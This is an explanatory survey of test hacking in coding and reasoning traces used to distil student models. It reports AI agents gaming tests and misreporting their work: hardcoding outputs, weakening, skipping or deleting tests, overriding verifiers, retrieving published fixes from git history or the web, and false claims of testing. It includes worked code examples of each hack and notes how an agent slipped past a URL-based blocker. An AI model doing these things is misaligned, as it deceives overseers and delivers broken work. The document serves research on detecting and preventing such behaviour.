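# Test hacks in distilled coding and reasoning traces, and whether student models inherit them

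## How traces become training data, and what counts as a test hack

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In coding and mathematics, these outputs are usually traces. A trace is the full record of one attempt at a task: the teacher's reasoning, its calls to tools such as a command line, what those tools returned, the final answer or code change, and the teacher's closing report on its work.

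Developers distil because it works well on small models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that small models trained on traces from its R1 reasoning model beat small models it trained directly by trial and error.

The teacher model was usually trained with an automatic check, most often a set of software tests. Models trained this way sometimes find ways to pass the tests without doing the task. For example, they write the expected outputs into the program, disable a failing test, or report a test run that never happened. A test hack is behaviour that obtains the check's reward, or tries to, without solving the task as intended. A trace that contains a test hack can end up in a student model's training set.

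### From teacher to student

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a model that already solves some tasks some of the time. Developers sample several attempts at a task, score each one automatically, and adjust the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, use a typical set-up. They sample 16 attempts per prompt and give attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. In coding, the 1 requires every test to pass. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), converts the reward into an advantage, which sets how hard the attempt pushes the model and in which direction:

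$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The formula uses only whether an attempt passes, so a hack that passes gets the same +1.7 as a genuine solution. On a hard task, a hack may be the only one of the 16 attempts to pass, and its advantage is then about +3.9.

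In the standard procedure, as Tiwari and colleagues describe it, developers discard the attempts from the RL run, have the final teacher solve a set of prompts afresh, and train the student on the correct responses. Sampling many traces and keeping only those whose final result passes a check is called rejection sampling. Coding teams keep traces whose code passes the tests. For mathematics, as Cetin, Zhao and Tang explain in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), developers compare the traces with known solutions, then often have another model clean up the grammar and layout of the reasoning.

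*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1 as the best-documented case. DeepSeek began with a filtered set of reasoning samples, then ran RL on problems with checkable answers. Near the end of that run, it used rejection sampling to build a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. It then ran another round of RL. DeepSeek also released Qwen-based students, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that were trained on about 800,000 samples curated with R1.

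The teacher and student can be the same model. Cetin and colleagues point out that developers often use an RL-trained model only to collect traces, then fine-tune its original checkpoint on them and start RL again from there. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports fine-tuning a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own traces before RL. The model attempted each of a set of repository tasks ten times, and a single pass of fine-tuning on the 6,548 traces whose code changes passed the tests raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, from about 11% to about 20%. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) instead describes merging several teachers into one student. The teachers were expert models trained by RL in separate domains. Their traces were filtered to remove faults such as language mixing and overthinking,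 and the student trained on them then went through further RL. In all these pipelines, the student begins a new round of optimisation against an automatic check with the habits it took from its traces.

### What the student imitates

The student learns from traces by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a work on training models to use software tools, gives the loss, the quantity that training drives down, in a form that suits most agent pipelines:

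$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=1}^{|z|} m_t \, \log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

In this formula, $z$ is a whole trace as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set. The factor $m_t$ is 1 for each token the teacher wrote and 0 for all other tokens, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given everything before it. Developers mask all other tokens, especially tool outputs, so the student reads them as context but does not learn to produce them. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach for repository work.

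This expression does not include the reward. The check helps decide which traces enter $\mathcal{D}$, but every unmasked token in those traces then carries the same weight, whether it belongs to a correct line of code, to reasoning about how to get round a test, or to a closing report that all tests pass, even if that report is false. The student never learns to write the tool outputs, but they still affect what it learns to do. A trace in which two failed test runs precede an edit to the test file trains the student to edit the test file after two failures.

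Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, note that minimising this kind of loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the student, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A perfect fit therefore reproduces the frequencies in the data. If the teacher rewrites the checking script in 2 of every 100 traces that reach a certain kind of dead end, a student that fits the data perfectly will do so 2% of the time in the same situation. Real students fit their data imperfectly and generalise beyond it, so their actual rate could be higher or lower than 2% and can only be found by experiment.

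Developers can also mask parts of the teacher's own output. In the 72-billion-parameter experiment, the researchers masked every turn that had triggered a formatting error. This kind of mask doesn't cover a hack written in valid syntax, so the student still trains on it.

### The tasks and their checks

Most repository tasks come from the history of real projects. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) starts with a merged pull request (a change that a project's maintainers accepted) and its linked issue (a description of the bug or missing feature). They split the change into a fix patch and a test patch, then return the repository to its state before the fix. A script runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The script is valid only if it fails on the old code with the new tests added and passes once the fix is also applied. The model reads the issue, works in the repository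 and submits its own patch. Visible tests are those the model can read while working, and hidden tests are used only for grading.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, put the relation between tests and task into a short formula:

$$\mathcal{B}(T_0) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(P) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(G)$$

$\mathcal{B}(T_0)$ is the behaviour that the tests check, $\mathcal{B}(P)$ is the behaviour that the task description requires, and $\mathcal{B}(G)$ is the behaviour of the developers' reference solution, including choices that the description doesn't require. A patch that passes the tests is guaranteed to agree with the task only on $\mathcal{B}(T_0)$, so it can still have faults, honest or otherwise, in required behaviour that the tests don't check. Each set contains the one before it only if the task is well made. The Qwen Team found tasks where this doesn't hold, including one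 where a correct solution failed because a test required a misspelt output message.

A mathematics task needs a simpler check. One example from Cetin and colleagues asks for the range of $q(x) = x^4 + 4x^2 + 4$ on the domain $[0, \infty)$. The model reasons at length and puts its final answer in a box, and the check compares the box with the stored answer, $[4, \infty)$. The model has no test file to edit. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Countdown-Code* that the check and the real goal nearly coincide in such tasks, which leaves no natural loophole. Their argument holds for the answer but less well for the trace, because the check covers only the box, and a lucky guess gets the same score as a derivation.

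### Six hacks on one small function

An invented project has three files. `stats.py` should contain a function `median`. `test_stats.py` contains two tests, and `check.py` runs them and returns `True` or `False` as the reward.

```python
# test_stats.py
def test_odd():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2

def test_even():
    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

The teacher's first attempt takes the middle element of the sorted list. It forgets that a list of even length has two middle elements, whose average is the median:

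```python
# stats.py
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
```

`test_even` fails, since the function returns 3. The honest repair is to average the two middle elements. The hacks start from the same failure.

**Special-casing** returns the expected output for the particular inputs in the tests. Hardcoding, as here, is its plainest form.

```python
def median(xs):
    if sorted(xs) == [1, 2, 3, 4]:
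        return 2.5
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
```

Both tests now pass, but `median([10, 20])` still returns 20 instead of 15. A less obvious version of this hack reads the expected values from the test file at run time.

**A weakened assertion** leaves the test in place and lowers the bar until the wrong answer clears it:

```python
def test_even():
    assert abs(median([4, 1, 3, 2]) - 2.5) < 1
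```

**A skipped test** never runs:

```python
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="flaky")
def test_even():
    ...
```

**An overridden verifier** makes the tests irrelevant:

```python
# check.py
def verify():
    return True
```

These last three are forms of test tampering, which can happen in many more places in real repositories. The Qwen Team's catalogue includes changes to stored reference outputs, dependency versions, timeouts, retry counts and the settings that select which tests run.

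**A looked-up solution** comes from a place the task did not intend, such as a later commit left in the repository's history:

```bash
git log --all --oneline -S "def median"
git show 4f2c9a1:stats.py > stats.py
```

Other versions fetch the original pull request from the web or search for the exact title of the issue.

**A false report of testing** needs no code. For example, the teacher corrects the function, runs nothing, and ends with "I fixed the even-length case and ran the full test suite; both tests pass." This is an unsupported verification claim, a statement that something was run or checked when the trace does not show that it was. The claim cannot change a test result, but it can still earn reward when a language model grades the trace, because such judges sometimes rely on confident closing language.

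Each hack leaves its mark in a particular part of the trace.

| Hack | Where it appears in the trace | Does it show in the final files? |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing | Edit to the solution file | Yes |
| Weakened assertion | Edit to the test file | Yes, unless the grader restores its own tests |
| Skipped test | Edit to the test file or test settings | Yes, unless the grader restores its own tests |
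| Overridden verifier | Edit to the checking script | Yes, unless the grader restores its own script |
| Looked-up solution | Tool calls and their outputs | No, the code looks ordinary |
| False report of testing | Closing report | No |

The model often states the hack in its reasoning before carrying it out. In one trace that Khalifa and colleagues print, the model fails to find a solution, then writes that it can override the test suite to guarantee a pass, and does so. Under the SFT loss, a student would train on both that sentence and the edit. In the lookup case above, the student would train on the two commands but none of the copied `median` code, because the second command writes the function to the file without displaying it.

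### Hacks, honest bugs and overfitting

Khalifa and colleagues built a small environment in which they can define a hack exactly. The task is the arithmetic game Countdown: combine the given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and another with the function that verifies it. It may edit both. Two rewards apply:

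$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \text{ if the (possibly edited) test returns True, else } 0$$

$$R_{\text{true}} = 1 \text{ if the expression solves the original problem, else } 0$$

A hack is a trace with $R_{\text{proxy}} = 1$ and $R_{\text{true}} = 0$. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57, one model replaced the verifying function with one that always returns `True`. Another changed the target to 175, the value of $96 + 83 + 6 - 10$. The definition works here because the original test is exact. A wrong expression submitted without tampering fails the test, so a trace can have $R_{\text{proxy}} = 1$ and $R_{\text{true}} = 0$ only if the model tampered with a file.

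In ordinary coding tasks, a bug can produce the same scores as a hack. Suppose `test_odd` were the only visible test for `median`. The teacher's first attempt would pass it but would still be wrong on every list with two different middle elements, so it would score 1 and 0, as a hack does. The Qwen Team distinguish the two by the source of the error. An ordinary false positive (a wrong solution that the check accepts) comes from a gap in the tests, while a hack comes from what the model did to pass. Two patches in Yao and colleagues' audit show the contrast, and both pass their tests. In the first, a programming-language interpreter handles reversed slices correctly except when a list is assigned to a reversed slice of itself, a case the tests never try. In the second, the tests require one compressed file to be shorter than another, and the patch cuts bytes off the end of a valid file until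 it is shorter, which makes the file invalid.

Separating such cases requires reading the code. When Khalifa and colleagues moved to standard programming benchmarks, they used another language model to do this, and its verdicts agreed with human annotators moderately to substantially (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81). They count a function as a hack if it compares its input with the lists in the visible tests and returns the matching totals. They call a sort-based algorithm that omits one boundary condition "test-case overfitting" and do not count it as a hack. The Qwen Team use a similar term, "visible-test overfitting", differently, for code that branches on test inputs and expected strings, which is special-casing.

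Some code is hard to classify as either a test hack or an honest attempt. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark that gives coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) describe programs that solve small inputs by brute force and return a fixed value, such as 0, for all large ones. They classify these "heuristic solutions" as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, because a model's best effort at a problem it cannot solve might look much the same. This choice is defensible, but two audits of the same traces can report quite different rates depending on whether they follow it.

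The "teacher hacking" in the title of Tiapkin and colleagues' paper is different from test hacking. It occurs when a student keeps getting closer to its teacher but moves away from the true distribution, because it exploits the ways the teacher fails to match that distribution. This can happen without any tests or any cheating in the traces.

The proxy-and-true definition also misses some hacks entirely. In *EvilGenie*, Google's Gemini agent modified the test script before its last run, but its solution passed the original script too, so both rewards would be 1. Both rewards are also 1 when an agent looks up the solution, because the copied patch does fix the bug. The definition misses failed attempts as well. Anthropic's Claude Code hardcoded a handful of test cases on some problems and still failed other visible tests, so the proxy reward is 0. A broader definition that includes attempted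 hacks, whether or not they earn the reward, catches all of these cases, but applying it requires the whole trace and not just the two rewards.

The true reward is hard to obtain outside a toy environment. Gabor and colleagues approximated it with up to ten held-out tests per problem, but the approximation erred in both directions. Some legitimate programs failed a held-out test because they were slow or missed an edge case, while three heuristic solutions from Claude Code passed every held-out test without solving the problem in general. On a few problems, the test suite accepted only one arbitrary output out of several valid ones. A legitimate program has almost no chance of passing those tests, and the agents hacked those problems far more often.

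The scheme does not cover false reports, because both rewards describe the work, not the agent's account of it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that an agent can report accurately on a task it did not finish, or inaccurately on one it completed successfully. In one of their cases, an agent added calls to set up a database and said that the missing tables would now exist. It had made the edit, but the set-up routine discarded every command it received, and the user met the same errors after restarting the server. Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful if it contradicts the records or goes beyond what they establish. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, counts only contradictions. One report that contradicted the records came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which said that its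 final program produced the required output on both development cases, although the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

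## How often coding models' traces contain test hacks

Published rates of test hacking range from under 1% of attempts to about 90%. Most of the spread comes from what the auditors counted and what the agents could access. An agent that can read the test file can hardcode answers, while an agent with internet access can download the fix that the project's maintainers already wrote. Some auditors count every search for such a fix as a hack, and others count only hardcoded outputs and edited tests.

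### The Qwen Team's review of its own model

The most detailed breakdown is in *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026). The Qwen Team ran an automated review of attempts by Qwen-Turbo, one of their own models, at the repository tasks they use for training. The review covered the full log of each attempt: commands, files opened, test runs, network requests, edits, and operations in git, which stores a project's history. The team defined seven behaviours and listed the visible signs of each.

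They had already closed the best-known loopholes by removing every commit later than the original pull request from each repository's history and cutting network access for tasks that do not need it. The shares in the table are what remained after these changes.

| Behaviour | What it covers | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Difference from overall pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | Code shaped around the visible tests' inputs, names or expected strings | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
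| Repository-history mining | Searching the local project history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Deciding what to submit by guessing how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changing test settings or the environment the tests run in | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| External fix lookup | Searching outside sources for the issue, pull request or package that holds the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
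| Solution artifact retrieval | Fetching or applying the fix itself, such as the pull request's diff | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| Test-oracle tampering | Changing tests or stored expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| All attempts | | | 59.99% | |

The Qwen Team call these behaviours "hacking-susceptible", and the shares are not counts of confirmed hacks. Their examples show how broad the categories are. In the example of test-oracle tampering, the agent creates a new file in the test directory to reproduce a bug in Django, a web framework. In the example of visible-test overfitting, from the date library Carbon, the agent noticed that the tests set the default conversion factors and expected calendar arithmetic, so it wrote a branch for that setting. The branch could be overfitted to the tests or a reasonable interpretation of what the maintainers wanted. The signs of history mining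 include `git log` and `git grep`, which programmers routinely use for legitimate work. The team report no human check of these labels, so the true share of special-casing could be well below 30%.

The rows also can't be added up, because one attempt can show several behaviours. The share of attempts with at least one of them is somewhere between 30% and 83%.

Attempts with any of the five behaviours that depend on the environment (history mining, both kinds of tampering, overfitting and evaluator-aware patching) passed less often than average. The Qwen Team interpret this as a sign that hardening had made those loopholes less effective. Task difficulty could also explain the pattern. If an agent changes test settings only after honest repairs fail, tampering will be more common on tasks it was likely to fail anyway. Separating the two explanations would require comparing attempts at the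 same task. The correlations between these behaviours and passing are also weak. The strongest, for harness tampering, is −0.113 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Fetching the fix itself is the clear exception. It was rare, but 72.34% of the attempts that did it passed. Attempts that tampered with the test settings or environment also passed often (41.47%).

### How hacking grows during the teacher's training

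A hack that passes the tests earns the same reward as a real solution, so a model that rarely hacks at the start of reinforcement learning can end up hacking often.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes this growth in a software-engineering model trained by RL on repository tasks. Before training, Qwen's developers removed the branches, tags and remotes (stored links to the online copy of a project) through which an agent could find the later fix. Later in training, agents began to reconnect the repository to GitHub with `git remote add`, or to download the history with `git clone` or `curl`.

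The developers kept network access because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. They blocked any command that combined a repository link with a word such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After inspecting traces by hand, they reported that the hacks had effectively disappeared. However, such a rule only blocks the addresses it covers. In one attempt printed in *The Verification Horizon*, the agent requests a diff from `patch-diff.githubusercontent.com`, which a rule that looks for `github.com` and a project name might miss.

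The developers then distilled this model and three other specialised models into the released Qwen3-Coder-Next. Distillation could have passed on any shortcut that the blocker had not stopped.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar run with Qwen3-32B, in environments that still contained future commits. The developers counted strings such as `git log --all` in the model's attempts and reported that it tended to get reward by looking at those commits. Keyword counts are a rough measure, because the same command has ordinary uses. The developers then switched to cleaned environments and found no such hacking in their own model.

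How fast hacking grows during training depends heavily on the set-up. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models in a coding environment with a loophole and no countermeasures. The 4-billion-parameter model ended with a hack rate of 79.0%, and the 8-billion-parameter model with 75.2%. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tried many variations of RL on exploitable tasks with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. A plausible reason is that RL can only strengthen what a model already tries, so if none of the 16 attempts at a task contains a hack, there is no hack to reward.

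The Qwen Team measured the effect directly by running RL for Qwen-Turbo with and without a behaviour monitor. The monitor checks the full log of each attempt for known shortcuts, such as searching for the original pull request, opening its diff or querying a commit hash. If it finds one, it penalises the tokens involved. At intervals during training, an agent reviews a sample of new attempts, prioritising those that passed or set off the monitor, and the team adds recurring new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

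In the run without the monitor, the ordinary pass rate could stay high while the model's performance without shortcuts fell sharply late in training. The next table splits the total final pass rates into clean passes, in which the monitor found no shortcut, and hacked passes, in which it found one.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
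|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

About four in ten of the unmonitored model's passes relied on a shortcut, but a developer who looked only at the last column would choose it as the better teacher.

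The fall from 28.57% to 0.56% shows that the model mostly stopped looking up solutions in ways the monitor could detect. It does not show whether visible-test overfitting, the most common behaviour in the review, also declined. The Qwen Team scored both models with the monitor they had used in training, so a shortcut missing from its list counts as a clean pass. The patterns they describe also involve finding the fix rather than writing code to get around the tests.

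### Hardcoding and test edits in EvilGenie

EvilGenie, a benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, gives cleaner numbers for hardcoding. It uses 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, an existing collection. For each problem, the agent gets ten minutes and a folder containing the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that runs them. The agent can read, edit and run all of these, but cannot search the web. The researchers do not tell it about the held-out tests.

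Three methods flagged suspicious attempts: language-model judges, the held-out tests and a check for edits to the test files. A human then reviewed the flagged cases. The rest were only spot-checked, so the rates are lower bounds. Nine of the 154 problems are ambiguous because their tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. The table gives the results for three commercial agents with models from 2025.

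| Behaviour | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Codex (GPT-5) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **145 unambiguous problems** | | | |
| Hardcoding | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Heuristic solution | 20.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Test files changed | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Test files deleted | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| **9 ambiguous problems** | | | |
| Hardcoding | 33.3% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| Heuristic solution | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0% |

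Clear hacks were rare on the sound problems, with one for Codex, three for Claude Code and one for Gemini. Gemini's deletions look like tidying up, since it removed the test files only after its solution had passed. Counting heuristic solutions as hacks changes Claude Code's rate the most, from 2.1% to almost 23%. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hardcoded answers in three cases, Claude Code in four and Gemini in two. Each case moves the rate by 11 percentage points, but the gap between sound and ambiguous problems is large for all three agents.

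Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro, in one shared framework. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out for hacking unambiguous problems, while o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked ambiguous ones more often than it did. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, newer and more capable versions hacked less, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 0%. The researchers caution that the problems stayed the same while the models improved. A stronger model solves more of them without hacking, but it may still hack on harder tasks that the benchmark does not contain.

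GPT-5's measured hack rate was somewhat higher on longer, more complex tasks. The evaluation group METR found hacks in 18 of GPT-5's 789 attempts at research and software tasks, or 2.3%, while the rate on EvilGenie's unambiguous problems was 0.7%.

### Searching for the fix: open-weight models

Most models that produce traces for open collections are open-weight models, such as Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. Recent audits of these families focus on looked-up solutions and report far higher rates than EvilGenie does.

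In *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA tested three such models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 real issues in nine programming languages, with three attempts per issue. They counted an attempt as a shortcut if the agent tried to download the published fix, search the local history for future commits, search the disk for newer code, or write the fix from memory. The audit provides little evidence about test tampering because the instructions prohibited changes to tests and the submitted patch could contain only source files.

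They varied the network connection and the prompt. The stricter prompt told agents to write an independent solution, listed the forbidden sources, and warned that the solution would be discarded if the agent used them. Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts in which the agent tried a shortcut, followed by the share in which a shortcut helped and the patch passed.

| Model | Default prompt, network on | Default prompt, network off | Stricter prompt, network on |
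|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7% / 35.7% | 58.7% / 15.2% | 14.2% / 2.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% / 63.9% | 83.3% / 18.6% | 9.8% / 2.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% / 72.1% | 91.0% / 26.3% | 13.8% / 5.7% |

With network access and the default prompt, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next passed 89.6% of the time, and a shortcut helped in about four out of five of its passing traces. Without network access, the models tried shortcuts about as often but succeeded less often, and almost all the remaining successes came from memory. Searches of the local commit history never worked because the researchers had removed the future commits.

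Engineers wrote the tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark from scratch, so there is no original pull request to copy. Under the default prompt, the three models still tried a shortcut in 55.5% to 89.1% of attempts, but shortcuts contributed to a pass in at most 7.7%.

The stricter prompt had a large effect, though perhaps not quite as large as the table suggests, because the judges can miss shortcuts when a model has been told not to take them. The judges were the same three models being tested, and they decided by majority vote. On 100 attempts by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under the stricter prompt with the network on, human readers found a successful shortcut in 33 and the judges in only 10. The researchers gave priority to tasks on which labels differed between settings, so these figures are not estimates for the whole benchmark.

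*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models in an environment with almost no answers to find. Eight models from DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax worked on 20 tasks from Linux, the video library FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. They had no network access or future commits, and they could read the code and propose a fix but not edit anything, which rules out special-casing and test edits. Gui ran each model three times per task and recorded whether any run contained a search for the answer, so the results are shares of tasks rather than of attempts.

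On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, both MiniMax models searched on nine. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash searched on six, and GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and MiMo-v2.6-Flash searched on four. Kimi K2.7 only queried installed packages, on a task about a build failure, and Gui considers that ordinary work. Two of the full set of 20 tasks had no searches. They involved a malformed email address in a copyright notice and a missing file-type label, and were among the easiest.

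In one printed trace, GLM-5.3-Flash was repairing a video decoder and recalled that FFmpeg's maintainers had already fixed the bug. It tried to download the current source, checked whether the connection had failed, and looked for other branches that might hold later commits. When it found nothing, it worked out the fix from the code. A trace like this in a training collection could end with a legitimate patch that passes every test, but a student model would still train on the commands used to look for the existing fix.

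Gui also tested Claude Opus 4.8, found nothing beyond the package query, and concluded that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Evidence from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, suggests otherwise. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an auditing agent read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by the same model at its highest effort setting. The model found the merged fix on the public web in 57% of attempts and in the local git history in 9%. Of the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix. The audits used different tasks, instructions and effort settings, but the most obvious difference is that Jain's agents had a working internet connection and a git history that still contained the answers. Gui's environment was sealed and read-only, so the lack of searching there is weak evidence about what a model will do in an open one.

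When Jain sealed the history and restricted the network, the pass rate fell 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. Before the change, about 55% of all attempts had passed using a retrieved fix, so the model could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking anything up. Gui's results suggest that difficulty makes searching more likely, but a model with easy access may also look up answers it does not need.

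### Why a benchmark rate does not carry over to a trace collection

The mix of tasks in a trace collection can by itself change the rate of test hacks several times over. Codex hardcoded test cases on 0.7% of EvilGenie's sound problems and 44.4% of its ambiguous ones. At those rates, about 1.1% of traces would contain hardcoding in a collection where 1% of the tasks were ambiguous, and about 9.4% would if 20% were. Real task pools contain flawed tasks, and *The Verification Horizon* reports that unclear instructions and mismatched tests were much more common among tasks that no attempt had solved. Benchmark designers may also select for difficulty. Gui chose tasks that models solve only some of the time because these were likely to provoke hacking.

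Which hacks a model can use depends on what it can access. EvilGenie's agents could read the tests but not the web, so they hardcoded outputs. The NVIDIA agents worked on public issues with published fixes, so they searched for those fixes. A teacher model working on new, private tasks in sealed environments would find few solutions, but it could still tailor its code to any tests it could read.

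Jain notes that hacking attempts increased when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping, which a trace builder might do to get more finished attempts. The type of flaw in a test can also matter. Gabor and colleagues compared EvilGenie's ambiguous problems with ImpossibleBench, whose designers altered tests so that no honest solution could pass. GPT-5 hacked about 0% of ImpossibleBench's contest problems and 44% of EvilGenie's ambiguous ones. They suggest that models are more willing to hardcode an alternative correct answer than a wrong one.

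The measured rate also depends on what an auditor counts as a hack. Ludwig and colleagues treat `git log --all` as an attempt to cheat, while Gui treats it as routine. Ludwig and colleagues also count code written from memory of the published fix, which Gui considers honest work. Yao and colleagues use a much broader measure and found that 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts by frontier models violated some requirement of the task. That figure is the share of passing solutions that were wrong, and it includes forgotten edge cases as well as deliberate hacks.

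The Qwen Team's review most closely matches the situation of someone building a trace dataset, because it covers training tasks rather than a benchmark. But its percentages describe one model in one hardened set-up, before any selection of the traces, so hacks have to be counted separately for other teachers. For example, these audits don't include the teacher in Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*, an open collection of repository traces. Its hack rate has to be measured from the traces themselves, as Khalifa and colleagues did when they found hacks in 1.2% of their traces from o4-mini.

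## Claims of testing that never took place

A trace can contain legitimate code and still end with a false report of testing. Auditors have found unsupported claims in as few as about 1% of agents' runs and in more than a third of their work reports. The low figures cover only claims of verification, while the high ones include any overstatement of what the work achieved. Agents appear to invent a test run less often than they run a real check and claim more than it established. Much less evidence exists on whether student models learn to make such claims from their teachers, and the most relevant experiment involves no code.

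### When the record supports a claim

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) studies coding agents that end each task by filling in a short form. One field, `verified`, takes true or false, and another gives the reason if the answer is false. The researchers treat `verified=true` as supported only if, after its last change to the source, the agent successfully ran a relevant check on the files it delivered. A correct patch isn't enough, because the agent may not have known it was correct.

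The `median` task shows how easily support can lapse:

```
1  edit stats.py      average the two middle elements
2  run pytest         2 passed
3  edit stats.py      add a case for the empty list
4  closing report     "All tests pass."
```

The same report would have been supported straight after step 2, but it is unsupported after step 3, even if the tests would still pass. The claim would also lack support if the agent had run only `test_odd`, or had tested a copy of `stats.py` in a temporary folder. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash could not edit a locked source file, so it inserted a replacement implementation into the test configuration. Tests run with that configuration exercise code that is not in the delivered source.

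Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, applies a stricter rule. Each repair task has two named checks, and a completion counts only if the latest result of each is a pass, the record ties that pass to a fingerprint of the final source code, and both checks pass again after the agent stops. A missing result does not count, and neither does "unknown", which means that the test runner failed before reaching the test. In one run, an agent using the Devstral Small 2 model edited a function in the web framework Django and used a name it had not imported. The test runner calls that function at start-up, so both test suites returned "unknown", but the agent still reported a fix. When Gao restored the original function during start-up only, both tests ran on the agent's version and failed.

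A patch can also be bad even when the model's claim is supported. In another of Gao's tasks, the `flush()` method of a Django output wrapper did nothing. Instead of fixing `flush()`, Qwen3-Coder-30B made `write()` flush the output. The official test passed because it only checks that some flush took place, but calling `flush()` still did nothing, and outputs without a flush method now crashed.

Conversely, an inaccurate report can contain a correct verdict. Gao asked two models to judge 16 checks from recorded results, which were sometimes incomplete. All 122 verdicts they returned were correct, but in 16 of the responses the models misstated recorded facts, and in another 11 they claimed more than the evidence covered.

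### What auditors found in agents' reports

In the broadest audit, Yang and colleagues studied real sessions between developers and coding agents in public repositories. They drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 reports that described work on a task. One author compared the claims with the session's record, and another verified the labels. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond it, and 57 of these contained three or more such claims. The researchers did not count a claim as unfaithful just because a test was missing, and they left out claims they could not settle from the record.

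That figure covers every kind of claim about the work. Yang and colleagues also classified, by type, a different set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because a claim can belong to several categories.

| Pattern | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | A plugin started correctly in an isolated test with a mock client. The agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung. |
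| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent cut a code checker's output down to a line saying that it had checked 236 files, then reported "All clean." |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented an untested guess about an audio component as the cause of a fault. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A health check passed on an older version of a service, and the agent reported that its new fix was healthy. |

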